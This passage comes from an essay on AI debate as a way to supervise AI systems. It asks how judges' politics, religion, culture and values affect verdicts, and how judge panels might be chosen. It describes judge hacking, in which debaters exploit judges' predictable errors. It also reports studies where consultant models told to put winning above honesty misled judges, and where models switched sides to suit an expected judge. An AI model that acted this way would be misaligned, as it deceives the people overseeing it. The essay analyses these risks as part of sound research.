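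Evidence is mixed on whether the older, five-foundation questionnaire works the same way across groups. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* describes a 27-country study by Iurino and Saucier in which the five-part structure failed in most countries because answers about supposedly different foundations were too closely correlated. The paper's own tests of Dutch translations could not establish that the questions worked the same way for men and women. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for five foundations in 30 societies, although the links between individual questions and foundations differed between WEIRD and other cultures.

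These results conflict less than they seem to. The 30-society study supports the claim that people everywhere have at least five kinds of moral concern. But if the questions are linked to those concerns differently in different cultures, a higher average score in one country doesn't show that its people care more about that concern. Estimating how far judges from two countries would differ requires average scores that can be compared across those countries.

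The new questionnaire seems to be an improvement. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such tests, reports that it has better measurement properties across 19 countries. But PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) notes that the questionnaire's developers acknowledged reaching only people educated enough to answer an online survey. Such people may differ less from country to country than their compatriots do, in which case the data would understate the differences between countries.

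The scores are also much less precise for one person than for a population. *The immorality of too much money* used the questionnaire in 20 countries and reports how consistently people answered the questions on each foundation, as a coefficient α, usually between 0 and 1. In Belgium, α was 0.88 for care but 0.68 for proportionality. If we treat α as the reliability of the score, the typical error in one person's score is √(1 − α) standard deviations, which is 0.35 for care and 0.57 for proportionality. These errors largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of Belgians, but one judge's proportionality score could easily be off by half a standard deviation.

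### Voters on a debating website

People who vote on online debates do nearly the same job as a judge of an AI debate. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from debate.org, where two users argued for and against a claim, usually over three or more rounds. Other users then scored the two sides on conduct, spelling and grammar, use of sources, and how convincing their arguments were, which carried the most weight. Many users' profiles also listed their political and religious views and their positions on a set of controversial issues.

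Durmus and Cardie tried to predict individual votes from the voter's beliefs and the language of the debate. For political topics, they used debates between a liberal and a conservative, and predicted which side each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. For religious topics, they used debates between people with different religious views, such as an atheist and a Christian. They kept only voters who had changed their position after the debate, and predicted which debater had convinced them.

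| Information used for the prediction | Political debates | Religious debates |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the side that wins more often) | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| Language of the debate | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Whether the voter shares a debater's ideology | 80.4% | 65.4% |
| Both | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| Highest possible score from language alone | 75.4% | 92.9% |

A method that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for everyone who voted on a debate, so at best it will be wrong about everyone in the minority. On political topics, even a perfect analysis of the text could have predicted only 75.4% of votes. Just knowing whether the voter and the debater were in the same political camp gave more accurate predictions. The true limit for text is probably lower than 75.4%, because a debate with only one eligible voter has no minority and counts as perfectly predictable.

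The gap between 80.4% and 59.6% makes the arguments seem less important than they were, because the language features were simple, such as the number of questions, polite phrases and signs that a debater had cited evidence. A current language model would probably predict more votes correctly from the same text, though it couldn't exceed 75.4%.

Among voters who changed their minds about a religious topic, shared religion was a much weaker guide. About two-thirds moved towards the debater who shared their religious outlook. This doesn't show that religion divides judges less than politics does, because the two analyses also include different voters, and people who have just changed their minds are presumably more open to argument than the average voter.

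Ideology may also have influenced votes in ways that it would not in an AI debate. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so a conservative could vote for another conservative without reading the debate, whereas an AI debater has no party affiliation. But most people on such a site probably argue for what they believe, so a voter who shared a debater's politics often already agreed with the conclusion. Similarity between the voter's and debaters' opinions on the controversial issues predicted 80.0% of votes on political topics, almost as many as shared ideology did. A judge of an AI debate on factory farming would also have opinions on the conclusion.

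### Rating an argument by its conclusion

Even a judge who knows nothing about the debaters may show the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. Psychologists use the related term "biased assimilation" when people readily accept evidence for their own view and look for flaws in evidence against it. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's classic 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Both groups also reported that their views had become more extreme, an effect known as attitude polarization.

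Later research supports the finding about how people rate arguments. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several examples. In 1997, Stanovich and West found that people's beliefs predicted their ratings of short arguments better than the arguments' actual quality did, and Thompson and Evans replicated this in 2012. Having people rate an argument once can't show whether it polarized them. The voters who moved towards a debater of the other religion show that reading both sides doesn't always strengthen people's support for their own side.

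Deans-Browne and colleagues ran their own experiment with 152 Americans. Participants first rated eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", from extremely false to extremely true. They then read one 75-word argument about each claim and rated its quality from 1 to 6. Some arguments gave good evidence, some contradicted themselves halfway through, and the rest relied on the endorsement of a politician, celebrity or organisation.

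On average, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. But the difference in ratings between people at opposite ends of the belief scale was larger, at 1.95 points. In an earlier experiment by Deans-Browne and Singmann, which compared only good and bad arguments, the effect of belief was about 2.5 times the effect of quality.

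These comparisons use people with the most extreme beliefs, so they show the largest effect of belief. Each step on the seven-point belief scale made a difference of about a third of a point. Two people one step from neutral on opposite sides would differ by only 0.65 points, less than the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one.

The averages also allow a rough guess about head-to-head debates. Give a judge a belief *b* from −3 (the claim is extremely false) to +3 (extremely true). Each step raised ratings of arguments for the claim by 0.30 and lowered ratings of arguments against it by 0.35, so belief gives the supporting side an advantage of

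0.30b + 0.35b = 0.65b.

Suppose one debater supports the claim with an appeal to authority and the other opposes it with a good argument, which is worth 1.45 points more. A judge at +3 would still prefer the appeal to authority, because her belief gives it a 1.95-point advantage. A judge at +2 would prefer the good argument, because her belief gives the appeal to authority an advantage of only 1.30 points. If the supporting argument were inconsistent rather than an appeal to authority, the judge at +2 would prefer it, but a judge at +1 would not. This assumes that a neutral judge would rate equally good arguments on both sides the same. It also assumes that people would rate competing arguments as they rate single ones, which the experiment did not test.

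Argument quality made about the same difference to participants whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. This is mildly encouraging for debate, since it suggests that a better argument can partly persuade even a judge who disagrees with its conclusion. Whether it changes her verdict depends on how strongly she disagrees.

Participants might give higher ratings to arguments they agree with because those arguments remind them of other evidence for the same view. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this with a surprise memory test in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. If the explanation were right, people should more often recognise statements that fit their beliefs, including ones they had never seen. Belief again affected the 112 participants' ratings more (1.2 points) than argument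 quality did (0.68), but it did not affect their memory consistently enough to explain its effect on the ratings.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out that relying on prior beliefs is sometimes reasonable. Someone with good evidence that human activity causes climate change is right to suspect that a clever argument to the contrary has a hidden flaw. A debate judge should likewise use everything she knows if she is instructed to decide which answer is right, but she should set aside her opinion of the conclusion if she is instructed to decide who argued better.

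In these experiments, nobody pointed out the flaws in a bad argument. A debater facing an inconsistent argument would quote the contradiction, which might make it harder for the judge to ignore. Experiments with AI debaters can test whether it does.

### From a group to a single judge

How well a judge's background predicts her verdict seems to depend heavily on the topic. Suppose liberals and conservatives each vote for their own side in 80% of political debates, which is roughly what Durmus and Cardie's result implies. Two voters from the same camp would then disagree 32% of the time, and two from opposite camps 68% of the time. In the self-driving car dilemmas, two people from the same country disagreed 37% of the time, and two from different countries 38% of the time. A panel of American liberals might therefore disagree much less often than a politically mixed panel about abortion, but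 about as often as a worldwide panel about whom a car should save.

Even on political topics, about one voter in five went against the prediction based on their stated politics. A survey of thousands of people can still measure each camp's average accurately, but a developer predicting one judge's vote would be wrong about a fifth of the time. Political labels would probably help less with judges who call themselves moderate, or who come from a country where "liberal" means something else.

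People who rate the outputs of AI systems differ in similar ways. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of safety ratings for conversations with chatbots. It records how votes are distributed across racial and ethnic groups, age groups and genders, whereas such collections have often kept only one final label per item, which erases any disagreement. Each conversation also has many raters from each group, so researchers can compare the disagreement within groups to the disagreement between them. If only one older woman had rated a conversation, a researcher could not tell whether her rating reflected her age, her gender or just her own opinion.

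When one group rates a conversation as unsafe more often than another, people within each group may still disagree about it. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other call it unsafe, two people from the same group disagree 48% of the time and two from different groups 52%. The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points, but two people from different groups are only four points more likely to disagree than two from the same group.

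Personality differences might explain some of the disagreement between judges that group labels don't. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) recorded people's personality traits and prior beliefs, showed them factual or emotional exchanges about social and political issues, and measured how much their beliefs changed. In a debate about caged hens, two judges with the same politics could reach different verdicts because one responds to statistics and the other to a description of a single cage.

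A more direct approach is to look at a person's past verdicts. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) models individual audience members on debate.org and uses only people who voted on at least ten debates, because fewer votes reveal little about a person. Even ten verdicts on religion and economics may poorly predict how that person would vote on factory farming, particularly if she has never thought about it.

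## What changes when the judge of an AI debate changes

Replacing the judge can change a verdict in two ways. The new judge may weigh the same transcript differently, or the debaters may adapt to the new judge and produce a different transcript. The votes on debate.org and the ratings of single arguments reveal little about adaptation, because nobody wrote those arguments for one particular reader. Experiments with AI debaters can test both effects.

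### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views. The other half were skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles, so each had a known answer. One claim was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people who feel ill.

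A judge began by calling a claim true or false and stating her confidence from 0 to 100. She then either read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single copy acting as a consultant, which argued for the correct answer half the time. Both lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions in each. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judge had no access to either. Afterwards she answered again. After discarding incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

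| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy, measured as the difference in judges' final scores, was 15.2 points for mainstream judges (71.1 − 55.9) and 4.7 points for skeptical ones (69.0 − 64.3). Their table shows that debate helped both groups equally. The advantages differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and skeptical judges better.

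Even the 4.7-point gap overstates debate's advantage for skeptical judges, because they happened to start 2.7 points higher in the debate sessions than in the consultancy sessions. If we compare gains instead, debate's advantage is 2.0 points for skeptical judges and still 14.4 for mainstream judges. The 4.7-point gap was also not statistically significant.

Consultancy hurt mainstream judges but not skeptical ones, and most of the damage came from sessions in which the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept their correct answer in these sessions, compared with 60.9% of skeptical judges. If mainstream judges had kept it as often as skeptical judges did, about 46 of their 76 answers in these sessions would have stayed correct instead of 30, and the group's final accuracy would have been about 63%, almost the same as its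 initial accuracy. Skeptical judges were also more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the consultant agreed with it (27.7% against 9.3%). Perhaps people who distrust official advice about vaccines also distrust a confident AI system, which is useful when the system argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from its judges, who were more practised and more carefully chosen. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then selected 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gains within the debate sessions don't rely on the comparison with consultancy, although a less thoughtful group might have gained less.

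### Keeping an answer and changing it

Debate helped judges keep correct answers more than it helped them change wrong ones. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Skeptical judges' pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two procedures. Debate led to fewer switches from right to wrong at every level of initial confidence when Rahman and colleagues grouped the sessions that way. The difference was largest among people who were right but unsure, of whom 11.8% ended up wrong after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Debate had no significant advantage among people who started out wrong, and those who were strongly confident in a wrong answer changed it slightly less often after a debate (33.3%) than after a consultancy (41.9%).

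Debate also improved the judges' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After talking to a consultant, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%. They were overconfident after debates too, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

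Most of these results depend on knowing the right answer, since a reversal is harmful only if the first answer was right. But even when we don't know the right answer, we can count how often judges changed theirs. Mainstream judges did so in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of consultancies, and skeptical judges in 28.2% and 34.8%. Judges therefore kept their original answer in about three-quarters of debates. On a factual question, this stability is welcome if most people start out right. If judges changed their answers as rarely in a debate on factory farming, the verdict would mostly reflect what they thought beforehand, and debate would do little to make verdicts depend less on who the judges are. People may be more or less willing to change their minds on a moral question than on a claim about masks.

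The two groups had similar final accuracy, and a statistical model of the debate sessions found no clear difference between them, with an odds ratio of 1.10 for a correct verdict (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). That interval leaves room for a fair-sized difference in either direction. More importantly, two equally accurate groups can still give opposite verdicts, so accuracy is a poor substitute for directly measuring how much verdicts depend on the judge. If one group is right about 71% of a set of claims and the other about 69%, they might disagree on as few as 2% of the claims or as many as 60%, depending on whether they get the same ones wrong.

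### AI judges with the same backgrounds

Rahman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with persona judges. They gave GPT-4o each human participant's age, politics, religion, education and COVID-19 beliefs and told it to judge as that person. When the debaters knew nothing about them, these persona judges were right in 77.3% of debates. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8%.

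Oddly, using background information to imitate human judges who were right 70% of the time made GPT-4o more accurate than both those people and GPT-4o without a persona. Yet the personas don't seem to have captured the individuals very well. The persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who were 77% and 70% accurate would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both would usually be right. Personas did bring the model closer to the human verdicts under consultancy, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%. Whether personas can stand in for people on a panel is a larger question.

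### Turning a judge from logic to ethics

Another way to vary the judge is to change its standards directly. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a system for debates on questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Two AI debaters challenge each other's beliefs, and a third model, the adjudicator, scores the challenger and the defender on logic and on ethics in each exchange. It combines the scores as

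score = w_L × logic + w_E × ethics, with w_L + w_E = 1,

and the side with the higher score wins the exchange if its lead is at least 0.15. Otherwise, the exchange stays unresolved.

One exchange from their experiment shows how much the weights can matter. An "Empiricist" debater cited a study in which brain recordings predicted people's decisions, and attributed the remaining errors to measurement noise. Its opponent, a "Supernaturalist", asked how it could rule out real randomness in the brain. The adjudicator gave the Empiricist's defence 0.8 for logic but only 0.3 for ethics, because it held that denying free will undermines people's moral autonomy. It gave the Supernaturalist's challenge 0.6 for logic and 0.5 for ethics. With equal weights, both sides score 0.55 and nobody wins. The Empiricist wins by 0.2 if all the weight is on logic, and the Supernaturalist wins by the same margin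 if it is all on ethics. If the adjudicator's scores stayed the same throughout, the Empiricist would need at least 87.5% of the weight on logic to win.

Giovannelli and Kent ran whole debates on "Does free will exist?" under these three settings. For logic, the adjudicator used deductive and informal reasoning and Bayesian reasoning, which combines evidence with how plausible a claim was beforehand. For ethics, it used a deontological standard derived from Kant, judging whether a position respects duties and treats people as autonomous beings.

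| Weighting | Empiricist wins | Supernaturalist wins | Exchanges left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% |
| Equal | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie. The result reverses, but not gradually, since moving half the weight to ethics made the Empiricist win more often. Most exchanges had no ethical content, so both sides received neutral ethics scores and logic still decided the outcome. The Supernaturalist came out ahead only when logic had no weight, and the adjudicator then left nearly three-quarters of the exchanges undecided.

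This test is very small and artificial. It covers one question and one pair of debaters, and the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played all three roles. Ten runs from the same starting beliefs show that the reversal isn't due to random sampling, but they can't show that it would happen on another question. Giovannelli and Kent tried two other topics, once each, but didn't vary the adjudicator's weights on them.

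The choice of question also nearly guaranteed the result. Kantian ethics treats free will as a precondition of morality, so an adjudicator that applies it will tend to penalise anyone who denies free will. In one exchange, the adjudicator gave the Empiricist 0.1 for ethics and called its position ethically harmful, without considering the quality of the evidence. Giovannelli and Kent attribute the Supernaturalist's advantage to this match between the question and the ethical standard. A debate about factory farming would be a fairer test, because Kantians disagree about what people owe to animals.

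The adjudicators also read different transcripts, because the debaters revised their beliefs after every round of verdicts and the debates gradually diverged. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of how a judge scores arguments from the effect of changes in the arguments themselves. Under the logical adjudicator, the Supernaturalist gradually replaced its claims about the soul with arguments from neuroscience. Giovannelli and Kent cite the growth in its evidence, from 2 items to an average of 8.7, as a sign that it was adapting. But the number grew even more under the other two settings, to 11.2 and 10.0, so the count alone isn't enough to show that the debater was responding to a logical judge.

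The ethics-only adjudicator also reached opposite verdicts in two runs where the debaters had nearly the same exchange about whether moral responsibility implies free will. Kantian ethics contains several principles, and the adjudicator did not always emphasise the same one. Telling a judge which moral theory to use therefore doesn't fully determine its verdicts, even when the judge gives that theory all the weight.

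### Simulated jurors from left to right

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) varied the judge's politics instead. Wu had GPT-5.4 invent 500 controversial criminal cases and 12 jurors, whose ideology ranged from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty AI models played each juror and chose a verdict from a list of possible charges, with and without a statement from the defendant. A legal expert ranked the severity of each charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

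Across the models, conservative jurors generally gave the harshest verdicts and liberal jurors the most lenient, with neutral jurors in between. This pattern persisted after jurors heard the defendant's statement, which left the verdict unchanged in roughly 70–80% of cases for most models. When the statement did change the verdict, jurors tended to be more lenient towards defendants whose background matched their ideology. One GPT-5 Mini juror explained that "as a mother" she felt compassion for a defendant who had feared for her baby.

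The experiment produced 432,000 decisions, but all came from the same 12 invented jurors. They were spread evenly over 11 ideology scores, so the neutral group can contain only one or two jurors. The jurors also differed in age, race, occupation and religion, so politics may not explain every difference in their verdicts.

The instructions also made a difference between conservative and liberal jurors likely. The prompt told each model that its background "may affect your decision", and one profile described a liberal juror as likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that gives this juror lenient verdicts is following the prompt. The result shows that the models consistently portray conservative jurors as more inclined to convict than liberal ones. Wu cites several studies that found the same tendency in human jurors, so the direction is probably right, but the models' verdicts don't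 measure how large the difference is between real people.

Wu compared the models with 12 human participants on 25 of the cases. The participants changed their verdicts after the defendant's statement about 30% of the time, a rate similar to the models'. But nearly all the participants placed themselves close to the political centre, so the comparison can't test the finding about ideology. The jurors also heard only one statement, with no reply, and an opposing debater might have narrowed or widened the gap between left and right.

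### Debaters who know who is judging

So far the debaters have mostly argued without a description of the judge. With one, they can tailor their case to that judge. The second judge from the weighted example (0.3 on suffering, 0.3 on liberty and 0.4 on tradition) had a total of −0.14, just short of voting for the factory-farming ban. Suppose debater A has one statement left, which can raise any one of the three scores by up to 0.4, to a maximum of +1.

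| Subject of A's last statement | Change in the score | Second judge's total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | +0.8 to +1.0 | −0.08 | Against |
| Liberty | −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.02 | Against |
| Tradition | −0.5 to −0.1 | +0.02 | For the ban |

A debater that didn't know the judge might well focus on suffering, its strongest subject, and lose. One that knew her weights would argue that factory farms have driven traditional family farms out of business. To win over the first judge, B would do best to attack the claims about suffering, which carry 70% of her weight. The two judges would then read different debates about the same question.

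Psychologists call this kind of argument moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Feinberg and Willer reported in 2013 that presenting environmental protection as a matter of purity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do, largely closed the gap between American liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Nobody contested the message their readers saw, but in a debate B could answer that many family farms depend on the same methods, or reframe its own case in return.

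Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models persuaded people in one-to-one conversations, especially when the models knew the person's background and beliefs. In their own experiment, persona judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges supervise best when debaters tailor the debate to them, but a difference of 1.2 percentage points is weak evidence for that.

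The evidence doesn't show that tailoring is harmless, either. Both debaters received the description, so any gain for one could have been matched by a gain for the other. Tailoring could also have changed many verdicts while leaving accuracy almost the same, if about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. And on a moral question, tailoring may help one side more than the other. If a judge cares only about tradition, for example, a debater defending an old custom has far more arguments likely to persuade that judge than its opponent does.

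Debaters that can choose their side can also pick the answer the judge already prefers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeatedly and in different words, and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently. Before a debate, they described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice.

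The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely gave up their own view when Carro and colleagues asked the same question without describing a judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they were going to argue alone, as consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they were going to face an opponent. An opponent therefore doesn't reliably discourage switching.

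But Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates, with no persona and an instruction to be objective, so the models never faced the vindictive judge they expected. The experiment shows which side models choose when they expect a certain judge, but not whether that choice would have helped them win. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of side affects a model's chance of winning.

Carro and colleagues found that models won more often when they defended their own views. This could mean that a model argues better for what it believes, or that the judge, another language model with similar training, agreed with it from the start. Two other results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. And Claude 3.5 Haiku usually picked the same side of a question whichever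 models were debating it, in about 85% of its verdicts on debates. The researchers suspect that the judge's own beliefs strongly influenced these verdicts, but one side may also have had the better case on many of the questions. A second judge with different values could have helped to separate these explanations, because it should still favor the better case without sharing the first judge's prejudices.

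### From tailoring to judge hacking

Tailoring can help a judge apply her own values, as when a debater truthfully tells the second judge that factory farms have displaced traditional farms. It becomes judge hacking when the argument works because the judge makes a mistake that the debater can predict. Suppose the claim about farms is false, but the second judge accepts it without question because she likes what it implies. Her vote for the ban then rests on an error, even though the argument appealed to something she cares about.

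Judges make many predictable mistakes that debaters can exploit. By the rough calculation from Deans-Browne and colleagues' ratings, a judge who strongly believes a claim would prefer a celebrity's endorsement of it to a good argument against it, so a debater on her side has little reason to look for a better argument. Some of the AI judges in Huang's tests favoured whichever option was affirmative, which a debater could exploit if allowed to phrase the question. Debaters can learn to exploit such mistakes without planning to deceive, because training will reinforce weak arguments if they win with a certain kind of judge.

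Hiding the judge's identity helps only partly. The human judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment wrote questions and comments in every round, and a judge who keeps asking about the rights of farmers reveals a lot about her values. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts from the same judges could also learn what they respond to without any description of them.

Debate's main protection against hacking is the opponent, and the COVID-19 experiment provides some evidence that this protection helps. Rahman and colleagues told their consultants that winning mattered more than absolute honesty, whether their assigned answer was right or wrong. About 36% of the mainstream judges who had been right at first were wrong after a consultancy, compared with about 13% after a debate. How the debate judges were selected may explain part of the difference, but having an opponent probably did make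 it harder to mislead people.

That protection works best against false claims. B can use statistics to refute a false claim about family farms, but it is much harder to refute an emphasis. If A spends three statements on a single suffering hen because the judge responds to individual stories, everything it says may be true. B can object that one hen is not an argument, but the judge may reasonably reply that the debate is about what happens to individual hens. Two people who agree on all the facts could disagree about whether A had informed the judge or manipulated her.

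With an answer key, a developer can check whether judges become less accurate as debaters get better at winning. If they do, the debaters are probably exploiting the judges' errors. Without an answer key for moral questions, the developer has only partial checks, such as explaining to the judge how an argument achieved its effect and asking whether the judge stands by the verdict, or changing the order of the speakers and the wording of the question. If the verdict changes, it probably depended on a trick, though an unchanged verdict may also depend on one that nobody has noticed.

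### The experiment that is missing

The human judges in these experiments decided COVID-19 claims with known answers. The debates about free will and moral dilemmas had no answer key, but their judges were AI models, as were the simulated jurors in Wu's main experiment. None of the four studies had human judges with different values decide AI debates on moral questions, the case that matters most for understanding how verdicts depend on the judges. As a step towards this, Carro and colleagues propose measuring judges' beliefs first, then testing whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs.

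Such an experiment would need to separate the two ways of changing a verdict. Researchers could recruit one group of judges who give tradition a lot of weight and another who give it very little, and have AI systems prepare a debate on factory farming tailored to each group. Judges from both groups would then read both transcripts, some of them twice to measure noise. If the groups disagree about the same transcript, they weigh the arguments differently. If the same group gives different verdicts on the two transcripts, the tailoring has affected its judgment, and it would be worth asking the judges afterwards whether they mind.

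## Who should sit on a panel of judges

Developers often train AI systems on ratings that someone else collected, so they never choose whose opinions the ratings reflect. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, call this mix of raters an implicit jury. In the collection of online comments they studied, that jury was 74% White. A developer who gathers verdicts on moral debates will also have an implicit jury unless she chooses the judges deliberately.

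Suppose someone needs twelve judges for a euthanasia debate on whether doctors should be allowed to end the life of an incurably ill adult who asks to die. Before selecting anyone, they have to decide where to look.

### Choosing a population

An AI company could draw its judges from its users, from one country or from the whole world. Suppose 65% of its users would side with the debater who supports euthanasia, compared with 55% of the country and 35% of the world (all invented numbers). A large random sample would represent each population accurately, but the global panel would reach the opposite verdict from the other two. The company would still have to decide which population to use, however well it sampled each one.

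Judges could be drawn from the system's users, since they are the people it talks to. But people too old, poor or ill to use the product would then have no say in how it discusses their deaths. Citizens of one country share laws on euthanasia and can vote to change them, so they suit a system that operates only in that country. Sampling the whole world suits a system that operates across borders, and it treats everyone equally. About two of the twelve judges would then be Indian and two Chinese, and roughly six panels in ten would have no American. The same verdict would also apply in countries that have reached different decisions about euthanasia through their own politics.

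Each option makes a moral assumption about why someone's opinion should count, such as that they use the system, live under the same laws or are simply a person. Asking a panel to decide which assumption is right doesn't help, because that panel would also have to be drawn from some population.

### Five ways to fill twelve seats

Once she has a population, the developer still needs a principle for choosing people from it. The main candidates would seat very different panels.

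| Principle | A possible panel for the euthanasia debate |
|---|---|
| Random sample | Twelve adults drawn by lot, most of them healthy |
| Balance by culture or ideology | Six religious and six secular judges |
| People affected | Incurably ill patients, disabled people, relatives, and doctors who would have to carry out the law |
| Expertise | Palliative-care doctors, medical lawyers and moral philosophers |
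| Openness to argument | Twelve people who say that a good argument could change their minds |

If judges are chosen by lottery, nobody picks them for their opinions, and on average each view gets the same share of seats as it has in the population. But with only twelve seats, a view held by one person in ten would be missing from 28% of panels (0.9¹²), and a view held by one in fifty would be missing from 78%. A larger panel would usually include people with these views, but they would still have only a small minority's influence, even on a question that matters far more to them than to anyone else.

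Balancing a panel by giving each camp equal seats guarantees minorities a place and stops the largest camp from deciding the question before the debate starts. But the designer has to choose which camps to balance, and six conservatives and six liberals could easily reach a different verdict from six religious and six secular judges. Equal seats also give people unequal influence when the camps differ in size. If 20% of the population is religious, giving them half the seats gives each religious person four times the weight of a secular person. This may be acceptable to someone who worries about majorities overruling minorities, but probably not to someone who believes in one person, one vote.

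In a debate on euthanasia, patients and their doctors know things about dying that healthy judges have to imagine, and the verdict will affect them. Online moderators also seem to favor including the people affected. When Gordon and colleagues asked 16 of them to compose juries to judge toxic comments, 10 gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. But people affected by euthanasia disagree with each other. A patient in pain may want the right to die, while a disabled person may fear that doctors will offer death instead of care. The number of seats each side gets may decide the verdict. Some of those affected can't sit on a panel at all, such as the hens in the factory-farming debate, who have the most at stake.

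Experts are harder to fool. In a debate about euthanasia, a palliative-care doctor would notice a false claim about pain relief, and a philosopher might notice that a debater had changed the meaning of "dignity" halfway through. The objection to relying on experts is that knowing more about dying doesn't give anyone authority over how much a patient's choice should count against the duty not to kill. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists "moral blind spots" among the flaws of human raters, along with limited attention and cognitive biases. But it assumes in its description of the problem that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory. Under that assumption, a developer can look for judges with fewer blind spots. In a debate about euthanasia, though, one judge may consider another's deepest principle a blind spot.

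Skill in debating is a kind of expertise too. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams compared AI-generated debates with human ones without being told which were which. They found the AI debates clear about values, but when asked which debate kept better to a central value, they chose the human one in 74% of comparisons. These judges are well qualified to decide who argued better, but that doesn't make their views on assisted dying any more authoritative. It probably makes more sense to have experts check the factual claims in a transcript and leave the verdict to others.

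### Screening for openness

Debate is pointless if no argument can move the judges, which is a reason to recruit only people who are willing to change their minds. There is weak evidence that such people would also benefit more from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges who were less sure beforehand improved their accuracy on factual claims by about four percentage points more than more confident judges did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

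Screening out judges with firm views on a moral question can change the balance of opinion on the panel, because firm views are usually more common on one side. Suppose 60% of a population supports legal euthanasia and 40% opposes it. Many opponents believe that killing an innocent person is always wrong, so 60% of them say that no argument could change their mind, compared with 20% of supporters. Removing everyone with a firm view, without asking which side they are on, leaves 48 supporters and 16 opponents out of every 100 people. Support on the panel is then 75%.

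People with firm views can still have open minds. A nurse may have become certain about euthanasia after listening to arguments on both sides for twenty years. People who change their minds easily may also be the most vulnerable to judge hacking. It might be fairer to ask candidates to state the best case for the side they reject, and to publish how many people on each side failed. This test would still favour articulate people and those who have spent time with their opponents.

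### Balancing demographics or balancing views

Developers can record age, sex and race more easily than moral beliefs, so they may balance a panel on those traits and hope that this balances its views too. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this works. In the study, 410 mock jurors answered questions about their backgrounds and attitudes, then decided a wrongful dismissal case. Using attitudes alone, the better of two statistical models correctly predicted 81.8% of verdicts in a test group of 137. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time. Adding demographic attributes such as race and gender did not change the model's accuracy.

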